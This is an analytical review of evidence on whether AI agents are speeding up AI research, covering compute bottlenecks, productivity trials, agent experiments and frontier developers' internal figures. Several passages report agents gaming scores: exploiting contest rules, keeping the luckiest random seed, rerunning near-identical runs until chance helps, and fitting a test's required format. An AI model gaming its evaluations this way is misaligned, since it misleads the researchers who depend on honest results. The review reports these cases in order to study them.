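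The 2023 figure is a long extrapolation, because the largest of these experimental models had fewer than 30 million parameters. It also leaves out improvements in data and anything invented after 2023. Ho and colleagues found the same effect negligible in their historical data. A controlled comparison is better evidence than historical data that the effect exists, but its size in frontier models remains uncertain.

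If Gundlach and colleagues are right, an algorithmic innovation helps a developer that can afford huge training runs more than it helps a small company, so compute would widen a leader's advantage even if nobody kept research secret. At the smallest scales, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold since 2012, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law would bring in ten years.

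Dependence on scale also makes growth in efficiency harder to interpret. One common change to the transformer, activating only part of the network at a time, saves about half the compute at any scale. A series of ever larger models with this change therefore stays about twice as efficient as the ordinary transformer. The same series appears to become 63% more efficient every year when compared with the LSTM, but only because the models are getting larger.

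Better algorithms may stop helping a research loop that runs on a fixed number of chips. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic quality and training compute. If training compute is 100, raising algorithmic quality from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it further does nothing until the developer gets more chips.

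They also offer a more hopeful interpretation. Developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected more compute every year. If compute stopped growing, they would have reason to look for algorithms that make better use of smaller runs, as academic researchers already do. Past data cannot show how well this would work, because compute at the frontier has never stopped growing for long.

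### Whether extra researchers can replace compute

A second problem for estimates of r is that developers were buying more experimental compute every year, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from the extra experiments. If AI multiplied research labour while the number of chips stayed the same, this compute bottleneck could keep progress well below what the estimated r implies.

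Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that its severity depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experimental compute:

- **Above 1.** Enough extra labour can make up for missing compute, so acceleration sustains itself if r is above 1.
- **Exactly 1.** Extra labour always helps, but r must be larger than 1 divided by labour's weight in research.
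- **Below 1.** Compute eventually limits research, however much labour there is. Acceleration could continue only if new ideas got easier to find, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Even the middle case requires a high r. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour's weight is also a third, r has to exceed 3. Of the software estimates above, only the one for checking logical conditions, at 3.5, exceeds 3.

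Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from what developers bought as prices changed. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A developer that can easily replace researchers with compute should therefore have bought far more compute per researcher. The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, but not for every year, so there are only 27 observations.

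The first version of the analysis compares labour with raw compute and gives an elasticity of 2.58. Each time researchers became twice as expensive relative to compute, developers used about six times as much compute per researcher. This suggests that the two are easy to substitute for each other.

The second version accounts for the growth of frontier models. It assumes that a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as a frontier training run, so research depends on how many such experiments a developer can afford. Their price rose faster than wages because training runs grew faster than computing got cheaper. This version gives an elasticity of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

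The two versions give different results because they assume different reasons for the same purchases. Suppose a developer buys six times as much compute per researcher. In the first version, it does so because compute is cheap. In the second, frontier models now take six times as much compute to train, and the developer is buying just enough for each researcher to run as many experiments as before.

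The data are too weak to show which explanation is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for experimental compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds constant the number of frontier-sized experiments, which is one of the inputs whose effect the second version tries to measure. Even the 2024 ratio is in doubt, since Epoch AI estimates that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year.

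The first version's result also depends on how one calculates the price of compute. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but in one check the elasticity fell to 0.89, below the dividing line. If raw compute were the right measure, allowing for the size of training runs should not have changed the result, but the result changed completely. This slightly favours the more pessimistic version.

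### Cheaper experiments and better evidence

Even if experiments are essential, researchers might learn more from the chips they have. Forethought notes that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, which helps if small experiments are informative enough. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. If experiments must keep up with frontier models, however, the savings disappear, because a developer that uses the same algorithms to train a stronger frontier model will need larger experiments too.

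AI researchers could also catch mistakes before a run starts, stop unpromising runs early, and focus on work that needs little compute, such as better prompts and tools for existing models. The bottleneck still led Forethought to halve its estimate of r, to between 0.5 and 2.

The findings of Gundlach and colleagues are a reason for caution about small experiments, because an innovation that needs scale can look unimpressive or even harmful in a small run. Researchers can test it at several sizes and extrapolate, but they may not do so if it fails its first test.

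Ho and Whitfill concluded that the debate needs new experiments, because further analysis of the same records would repeat the flaws in those records. A developer could randomly give research teams different compute budgets and compare how much each team improves the algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues propose varying the amount of labour as well, and replacing some of the people with AI agents to reduce the cost. A much cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute or both.

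Other experiments could train old and new designs on the same data to separate progress in algorithms from progress in data. But only a company with frontier-scale compute can check whether the results hold at that scale, and such companies have commercial reasons not to publish what they find.

### How far the loop is from sustaining itself

Cunningham and colleagues combine the available numbers in a rough test of today's research loop. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. The test has three steps:

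1. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so r is 1.
2. The elasticity of capability is 6.5, which means that 1% more training compute adds about 0.065 points to the index. One point therefore takes about 15% more compute. The calculation assumes that better algorithms are as good as more compute, so 15% more efficiency would also add a point.
3. With r at 1, 15% more efficiency takes 15% more research effort. The loop sustains itself if each point makes research at least 15% more productive, because each point then provides the effort needed for the next.

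One comparison uses a fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff estimated for themselves. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when the evidence for any uplift was inconclusive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% per point, so the loop has a little over half the strength it needs. The comparison is rough because the staff estimate appeared with a different model, Claude Mythos Preview.

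The table changes one input at a time. It uses continuous growth rates, so the 9% is ln(4)/16.

| Assumption | Productivity gain needed per point | Estimated gain per point |
|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 15% | 9% |
| r is 0.5 | 31% | 9% |
| r is 1.89, as in the language-model estimate | 8% | 9% |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year, so r is 2.1 | 7% | 9% |
| Better algorithms add half as much capability | 31% | 9% |
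| The uplift is twofold | 15% | 4% |
| The uplift is twelvefold | 15% | 16% |
| The uplift is fourfold, but labour's weight in research is a third | 15% | 3% |

The result changes if r is above about 1.8, which is within the range of published estimates. A higher r is the easiest way to reach the threshold, but there are also reasons to expect a lower r. Developers have recently given their AI agents far more inference compute for research. If that compute counts as research effort, effort has grown more than threefold a year, and r is lower unless efficiency has also improved faster.

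The fifth row matters if algorithmic gains depend on scale, because better algorithms are then a poor substitute for more compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, also assumes in its main estimate that algorithmic gains are the same at every scale. It acknowledges that if they are not, the gains at a fixed level of compute could be larger for developers with more compute.

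The last row is probably closer to reality than the first. Staff were estimating how much AI helps with their own work, but research also needs experimental compute, which AI does not multiply. If labour has a weight of a third, a fourfold uplift for staff raises total research output by only about 60%. The loop would then have to be about five times stronger to sustain itself, at the low end of Naam's range of five to ten.

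These figures all average over 16 points, so they would miss a recent increase. Suppose the uplift reached only 1.5 over the first ten points, then rose to 4 over the last six. The recent gain would be about 16% per point, just above the original threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. A developer could measure the gain directly by giving a new model to randomly chosen researchers while the rest kept the old one, then comparing how much research each group completed.

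## Experiments and field studies of AI's effect on research work

The fourfold uplift in that calculation came from Anthropic staff's own estimates of how much AI helped them. A 2025 randomised trial by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, showed how wrong such estimates can be. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which involved 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. Because they had listed the tasks beforehand, they could not make AI look better by writing longer code or splitting the work into smaller pieces.

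When the programmers used AI, they mostly worked in the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the programmers had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted time savings of almost 40%.

The slowdown was measured with models that are now long out of date, and the confidence interval was wide, from 2% to 39%. The setting was also hard for AI. The programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects had strict quality standards and about a million lines of code each. The gap between the programmers' estimated and measured speed still matters, because most figures for how much AI speeds up work inside AI companies are people's estimates of their own speed.

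### When people refuse to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, paying developers $50 an hour instead of $150. Its report the following February covered more than 800 tasks from 57 developers (METR, 2026). AI cut task times by an estimated 18% for the ten developers who had taken part before and 4% for the 47 newcomers, but both confidence intervals included zero.

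METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI. Some declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Another completed none of the tasks that the coin toss assigned to be done without AI. Some also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to report how long any one task had taken.

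Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time on four of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves two hours out of ten, or 20%. If the developer keeps those four tasks out of the trial, the trial will show no saving.

METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data only very weak evidence of how much. Measuring the speedup will get harder as AI improves, because the people and tasks that benefit most will be the first to drop out of the trial. METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks, and trials in which each developer uses AI for everything or for nothing. Fixed tasks are less like real work, and making some developers work entirely without AI would probably drive away even more of its keenest users. Comparing a new model with the previous one would avoid this problem, since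 nobody would have to give up AI.

### From code to finished software

Researchers can also observe people who choose their own tools, but they must then decide what to count as output. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) found 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes in studies of AI coding assistants. The choice of measure matters a great deal. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) applied several measures to the same set of more than 100,000 developers, using public activity on the code-sharing site GitHub and Microsoft's records of AI use.

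A matched event study compared developers before and after they adopted an AI tool with similar developers who had not adopted one. It matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active on the same date one year earlier. The study used this earlier comparison group because developers who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately.

The study covered three kinds of tool: autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types; interactive agents, which edit files while the person watches; and autonomous agents, which work on a task alone. The number of commits, or saved sets of code changes, rose by about 40% with autocomplete, 140% with autocomplete and interactive agents, and 180% with all three. The effect on finished software was much smaller. The table shows the gain from each tool 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

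| Measure of output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (proposals to merge changes into a project) | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | +10% | +20% | No estimate | 1.3 times |

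The last column adds up gains from different groups of adopters, so it is approximate. People may also adopt a tool just as they start a busy period, which would inflate its measured effect. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by applying their method to two tools without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, and Docker, a tool for packaging software, raised them by 23%. Busy periods could therefore explain only a small part of the 109% gain from interactive agents.

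The authors attribute the shrinking gains to the work people still do after the code is written, such as reviewing it and preparing a release. In their model, every stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, and the two are poor substitutes (the elasticity of substitution is 0.25). With values fitted to the autocomplete data, even unlimited free code would raise releases by only about 9% if human effort at the later stages stayed the same. Agents do better than the model predicts for a tool that only writes code, because they also help with later stages. As they take over more of those stages, the gap between code and finished software could narrow.

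The number of new iPhone apps released each month rose from 30,000–50,000 before coding agents spread to about 100,000 in April 2026, but total usage of new apps in their first three months, measured by the number of ratings, did not rise. The extra apps may be poor, or people may have had too little time to find them.

### What this means for research

An AI developer gains little from code that never leads to a better model. Before an experiment can improve a model, researchers have to run it, interpret the result, confirm it at a larger scale and combine it with other changes. If these steps slow research as review slows software development, AI will increase the number of experiments far more than the number of improvements that reach the next model.

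Two differences make the comparison less discouraging. A developer can use a better training method as soon as it works, without having to attract users, so the app-store figures are a poor guide. Experiments also often produce a score, which an agent can check more easily than a person's opinion of an app.

The size of the gain also depends on who uses the tool. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers but by only 62% among the most active quarter. Researchers at frontier AI labs are probably more like the most active quarter.

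Evidence is also mixed on how much more a better model helps. Demirer and colleagues found that the gain in commits among early adopters of the coding agent Claude Code rose sharply when Claude Opus 4.5 replaced Opus 4.1. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. It also points out that earlier field experiments compared having AI with not having it. Those experiments therefore cannot show how much each new model adds, which determines the strength of the research loop.

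### How a fivefold gain becomes a small one

Suppose a project takes 100 days, 40 of them for coding. If AI makes the coding five times faster, the coding takes eight days and the whole project takes 68, making the project about 1.5 times faster. The table shows what happens if other things change too.

| Effect of AI | Days needed | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Coding is five times faster | 68 | 1.5 |
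| Coding takes no time at all | 60 | 1.7 |
| Coding is five times faster, but checking the code adds 10 days | 78 | 1.3 |
| Coding is five times faster and everything else is 1.5 times faster | 48 | 2.1 |

Modest help with the rest of the project saves more time here than instant coding. The gain shrinks further if experimental compute limits research. If labour has a weight of one-third, making the staff 1.5 times faster raises research output by only about 14%.

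The arithmetic also suggests why people might overestimate their uplift. Suppose a researcher using AI spends 40 out of 100 days on coding that would take five times as long by hand. Doing the same work without AI would take 260 days, so the researcher might report an uplift of 2.6. But without AI, the researcher would probably have written much less code and spent the time on something more valuable. Some of METR's participants said they chose different tasks once they had agents.

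### Agents that optimise training

In other experiments, AI agents do the research without people. METR (2026) tried this in July on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight chips. Since May 2024, contestants had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

Agents tend to do better than people on a small budget and worse on a large one. METR calls the budget at which the two achieve the same improvement the agent's "expenditure horizon". To calculate it, METR first estimated that a 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500 at $150 an hour, based on interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates of the work behind each record.

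METR then ran six models, each for up to five days and about $10,000, starting from a record of about 86 seconds set in March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 produced no speedup that held up when METR repeated the measurements. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5% faster, and GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster. At the estimated price, $10,000 of human work would make training about 4% faster.

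The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer especially liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, but described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". Some tricks, such as stopping at the first measurement that reached the target, exploited the contest's rules and would not help anyone train another model.

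The horizons depend heavily on the assumed price of human work. If a 1% improvement by people costs $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. METR also included the cost of the agents' compute but not the contributors', although the two contributors it interviewed had each spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 on compute for all their records. The runs did not test people and agents working together, which is how developers mostly use AI.

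In METR's human data, the work needed for each 1% improvement stayed about the same while training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. In Jones's equation, this would make β close to zero, meaning ideas were barely getting harder to find, which is more encouraging for the research loop. METR doubts that the pattern would hold over a wider range.

### Agents working on an open problem

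The agents in an Anthropic experiment did much better. Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked them how a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). This matters because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

The experiment measured success by the share of the gap between two models that training closed. Suppose the weak model answers 60% of questions correctly, and the strong model would reach 80% if it trained on correct answers. If the strong model reaches 70% by training only on the weak model's answers, it has closed half the gap and scores 0.5.

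Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing code and posting their findings in a forum. They reached 0.97 after a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000. If the two people worked eight hours a day, the agents had about seven times as many hours, but they were still cheap at $22 an hour. The researchers had expected some of the agents' successful ideas to fail.

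People still did important parts of the work by choosing the problem, building a reliable way to score answers and, in the more successful of two set-ups, giving each agent a different direction to explore. Without those directions, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas. This supports Trammell's worry that copies of one model may be bad at producing different ideas, though here a few instructions largely solved the problem.

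Not all of the results carried over to other settings. The agents had worked with small models, the stronger of which had four billion parameters. Their best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, but another worked only on mathematics. When the researchers tried a third method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. The agents also looked for ways to raise their scores without solving the problem, for example by trying many random starting points and keeping the luckiest result.

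### The newest tests

*Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal et al., November 2026) tested whether AI agents could build most of the systems needed to make another agent. The six tasks include training a language model from scratch, teaching a model to code by trial and error, and running a large model for many users. Agents had 4 to 12 hours per task and no internet access. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the human-built system on five tasks and roughly matched it on the sixth, for $425 in model fees. It scored 1.25 on an index where the human-built systems score 1. The other ten combinations of model and software averaged 0.60.

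This is strong evidence that the best model can do research engineering, but the index probably overstates its advantage over human engineers. Engineers had not designed the comparison systems for these tests. In the training-from-scratch task, for instance, Opus 5.5 tailored its training schedule to the 12-hour limit, while the human recipe came from a much longer project. More than half of Opus 5.5's lead on the index comes from one task, preparing a model for further training, where it succeeded largely by teaching the model to finish its answers in the format the test required.

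Agents have done worse when they needed a new idea. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that neither had seen. Sol achieved 15% of the paper's gain, or 35% on a generous reading, mostly by adapting earlier methods. Fable 5 made no real gain. Both repeated almost identical runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 acknowledged this in its notes. A developer would have to pay people to check such results, which reduces the uplift. However, the test covers only one paper, and the researchers who wrote it had chosen to publish a success.

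A larger study found a similar weakness. According to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work*, 936 AI agents each produced a study, mostly on AI, within 12 weeks. Reviewers who did not know which papers came from AI rated the agents' papers more rigorous than the human ones. But only 20% of the agents' papers introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 89% of the human papers.

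These results fit the pattern in the software data. Agents are already very good at building and tuning things when they have a clear score to aim for, but much weaker at choosing a new direction. That may be enough to speed up AI progress considerably if most of it comes from many small improvements, as Hanson expected. If progress depends on occasional discoveries like the transformer, people will limit the pace for longer.

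### The missing full cycle

Few of these studies involve the staff of frontier developers. METR's trials and the GitHub study mostly covered open-source programmers, and the NanoGPT contributors worked on a tiny model. Frontier staff may gain more from AI because they get new models earlier, but they also work on large, unusual systems with long training runs, where AI may help less. The public experiments don't show which effect is larger.

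No experiment has followed a full cycle in which a better model helps make a successor that is itself better at research. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an attempt at a very short version of this cycle. A model with 27 billion parameters directly edited some of its own parameters, and the best edit raised its score on mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But every session started from the original model, so the gains did not build on each other.

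Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of a more capable frontier model, Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its safety training, and asked Sonnet 5 to correct faults such as deception. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap between the early version's score on safety tests and a perfect score. Anthropic's usual training closed 72% of that gap in the released version. This shows that a weaker model can do a substantial part of the work of finishing a stronger one. However, the work improved Opus 4.8's safety rather than its capabilities, and Anthropic did not test whether the model became better at research.

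Small experiments can't test the full feedback loop because the models they produce, such as a language model that an agent trains in 12 hours on four chips, are too weak to do the next round of AI research. A proper test would give two similar teams the same compute, but one would use the newest model and the other its predecessor. Each team would develop a successor, and the developer would compare how much research the two successors could do. This would take months and frontier-scale compute, which only a few companies have.

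## What AI developers report about their own use of AI

Since June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have published detailed figures on how much of their research AI does, and Google has published some. The companies gathered most of these figures themselves, often with their own models as judges. Some measure activity, such as code written or hours agents ran, and a few come closer to measuring progress.

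### Anthropic's code and staff estimates

In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released an early version of Claude Code. Anthropic's leaders have also cited 90% or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code.

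Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat for four years. It began to rise when Claude became able to run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster once models could work alone for longer. The timing is good evidence that AI caused the increase. But Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure the quantity of work but not its quality.

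Some of the extra code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic gained more reliable software but did not save four years of labour, because it probably would not have assigned an engineer to the job for that long.

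In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 research staff how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with having no AI, counting only projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much, which is the uplift used in the earlier calculation. Anthropic expects that the true figure was somewhat lower, and cites METR's finding that programmers overestimate their own speed. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

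### Can Claude choose the next step?

Anthropic also tested research judgement, which most accounts treat as the main thing people still contribute. It took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, gave Claude models only the work up to that point, and had them propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, shown how the session ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. It preferred the choice made by Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and that of Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time.

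This selection favours the models, since every human choice in it had room for improvement. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, and the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. If real research contained equal numbers of both kinds of moment, a model that scored 64% and 20% would improve on the researcher's choice about 42% of the time. It could still be useful as a second opinion if the researcher can recognise a better suggestion. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either score alone because both models were tested on the same moments.

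Anthropic tests each new Claude model by asking it to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times faster. Anthropic warns that real training runs would speed up far less, because the result depends on how inefficient the starting code is.

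### What it means for Claude to lead 26% of the work

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from level 0, with no AI involvement, to level 5, where AI works with no human involved. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that AI "leads" at level 4, meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At level 3, it does large chunks of the work under close direction.

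In August, Claude led 26% of the work covered by Anthropic's index, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into hundreds of categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. The index could be inflated if Claude overrates its own contribution, or if AI's successes appear in the records more often than people's later corrections.

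Even if the 26% figure is accurate, it does not measure how much faster the research goes. Suppose the percentages correspond to shares of working time. If the 26% took people no time at all and nothing else changed, research staff would be 1.35 times as productive. If the 64% of work at level 3 also took half as long, staff would be 2.4 times as productive. In this example, help with the tasks that people still direct closely raises productivity more than the tasks that Claude leads.

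### OpenAI's agents

OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%. Growth from such a low base shows that researchers changed how they work, but it is weak evidence of what they gained.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the research organisation. Before June, they had run for fewer total hours than people worked. Researchers ran more experiments each than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, although OpenAI notes that its available compute had also grown. Agents also took over much of the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding its regular sessions to help researchers with failing experiments.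 High-level planning remained a very small fraction of what the agents wrote.

OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated how often agents completed real research tasks unaided. The rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI cautions that better models may not explain the whole rise, because researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. The figures could overstate the improvement if researchers learned to avoid hopeless requests, or understate it if they began to hand over harder ones.

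Success rates also varied greatly with the kind of work. The table's right-hand column shows what each rate would mean for a hypothetical three-hour task if checking the agent's work took half an hour and a person redid every failure from scratch.

| Kind of work | Agents' success rate | Speed-up on the invented task |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | 2.7 |
| Answering technical questions | 72% | 2.2 |
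| Launching training runs | 35% | 1.2 |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% | 1.1 |
| Writing code to run finished models for users | 25% | 1.1 |

On the same assumptions, the rise from 23% to 46% would increase the speed-up from about 1.07 to 1.4. The agent would waste more time than it saved if its success rate were below about 17%. This helps explain how usage can suddenly surge after years of modest improvement. The assumption that checking takes half an hour is important, because OpenAI's researchers complain of work that looks finished but contains mistakes.

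The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, at the prices the company charges customers, up from $1,500 in September. The top tenth each used about $23,000 or more a day. These sums overstate what OpenAI pays to run the agents, but they roughly indicate how much it values the research, because it could have sold some of that capacity.

OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives the median answer as 40% of their team's members or 30% of its compute. If a team with agents and 60% of its people gets as much done as the full team without agents, the agents multiply its labour by about 1.7. This estimate still rests on guesses by people who use the tools, although they had to weigh the agents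 against something they value. It is far below the fourfold figure from Anthropic.

When OpenAI asked who had thought of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, its September model, researchers credited people with all of them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some researchers who worked on the initial training developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another had thought of the main idea but said it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. The evidence is limited, but it concerns coming up with ideas, the part of research that AI has so far affected least.

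### Google's measured savings

Google has published fewer figures on its researchers' daily work and more on particular improvements that AI found. In 2025 its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, described AlphaEvolve, a system in which Gemini models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score them, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a better way to assign jobs to computers in Google's data centres, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. It also made a calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%.

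AI also helps design Google's chips. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary parts of an arithmetic circuit for a future version of the TPU, the chip Google trains its models on. An older system called AlphaChip has arranged components on several generations of TPUs. Google reported that AlphaChip's layouts for the sixth generation needed about 6% less wiring than those of human designers.

These savings are more trustworthy than staff estimates because Google measured them against systems it was already using. They are also small. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, it improves by 1% about every three days, so AlphaEvolve would have to find such savings repeatedly to change the pace of progress much. Its developers called the gains moderate and said that the feedback from one version to the next took months. AlphaEvolve also cut the time needed to optimise such calculations from months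 to days, which could matter more in the long run than the 1% saving.

Google later released success rates for AI on its staff's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam combines them with OpenAI's to estimate the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. His estimates are about nine minutes at Google and, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. The comparison gives strong reason not to treat benchmark tasks as ordinary work, but it is weaker evidence that AI barely helps. As the table shows, an agent that fails often can still save time if people can check its work quickly.

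### Why output can grow faster than progress

The gap that the field studies found between code and finished software can also occur inside an AI company. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, argued in October 2025 that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would probably be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to generate a lot of very low-value code.

A comment under an analysis of the eightfold figure by METR's Thomas Kwa makes the point with a simple model. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on code, and every result needs code and other work in fixed proportions. Even instant coding would then only double their results, so they would need only twice as much code. An eightfold rise in code must therefore mean they now write about four times as much code for each result, or that the proportions are not fixed. Extra code may have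 some value, for instance by letting researchers test more ideas, but each additional line is worth less.

OpenAI's figures may show the same pattern. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), by a pseudonymous forum user, says the charts in the November report show code per contributor rising about eightfold while the number of experiments per researcher has nearly levelled off. A shortage of compute for experiments could explain the levelling off, but so could a shift to larger or better-chosen experiments.

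New bottlenecks have already appeared. At Anthropic, people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it, and staff have far more ideas and prototypes than the company can pursue. Anthropic now has Claude check proposed changes for defects before they enter the codebase. The company tested this review on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of its website.

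### An outside look at Anthropic's records

The best evidence on progress itself comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From mid-August to late October, Anthropic let METR interview staff and see data on training, compute and unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

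METR relied partly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate had been about 1.7 before METR added the newest unreleased models. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though this estimate is very uncertain.

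Part of the rise may have other explanations. METR notes that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period and that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check. Naam argues that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR's finding about training compute does not fully rule out this explanation, because a developer can also spend more on staff, data and experiments.

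OpenAI's progress looks less dramatic. On OpenAI's version of the index, frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. That is 17% faster, although the estimates cover different periods and may not include the same models. If AI had doubled the pace of research at Anthropic, one would expect a larger effect than this at a competitor whose staff also use agents all day. OpenAI may be using agents less effectively, or something specific to Anthropic may explain part of its acceleration.

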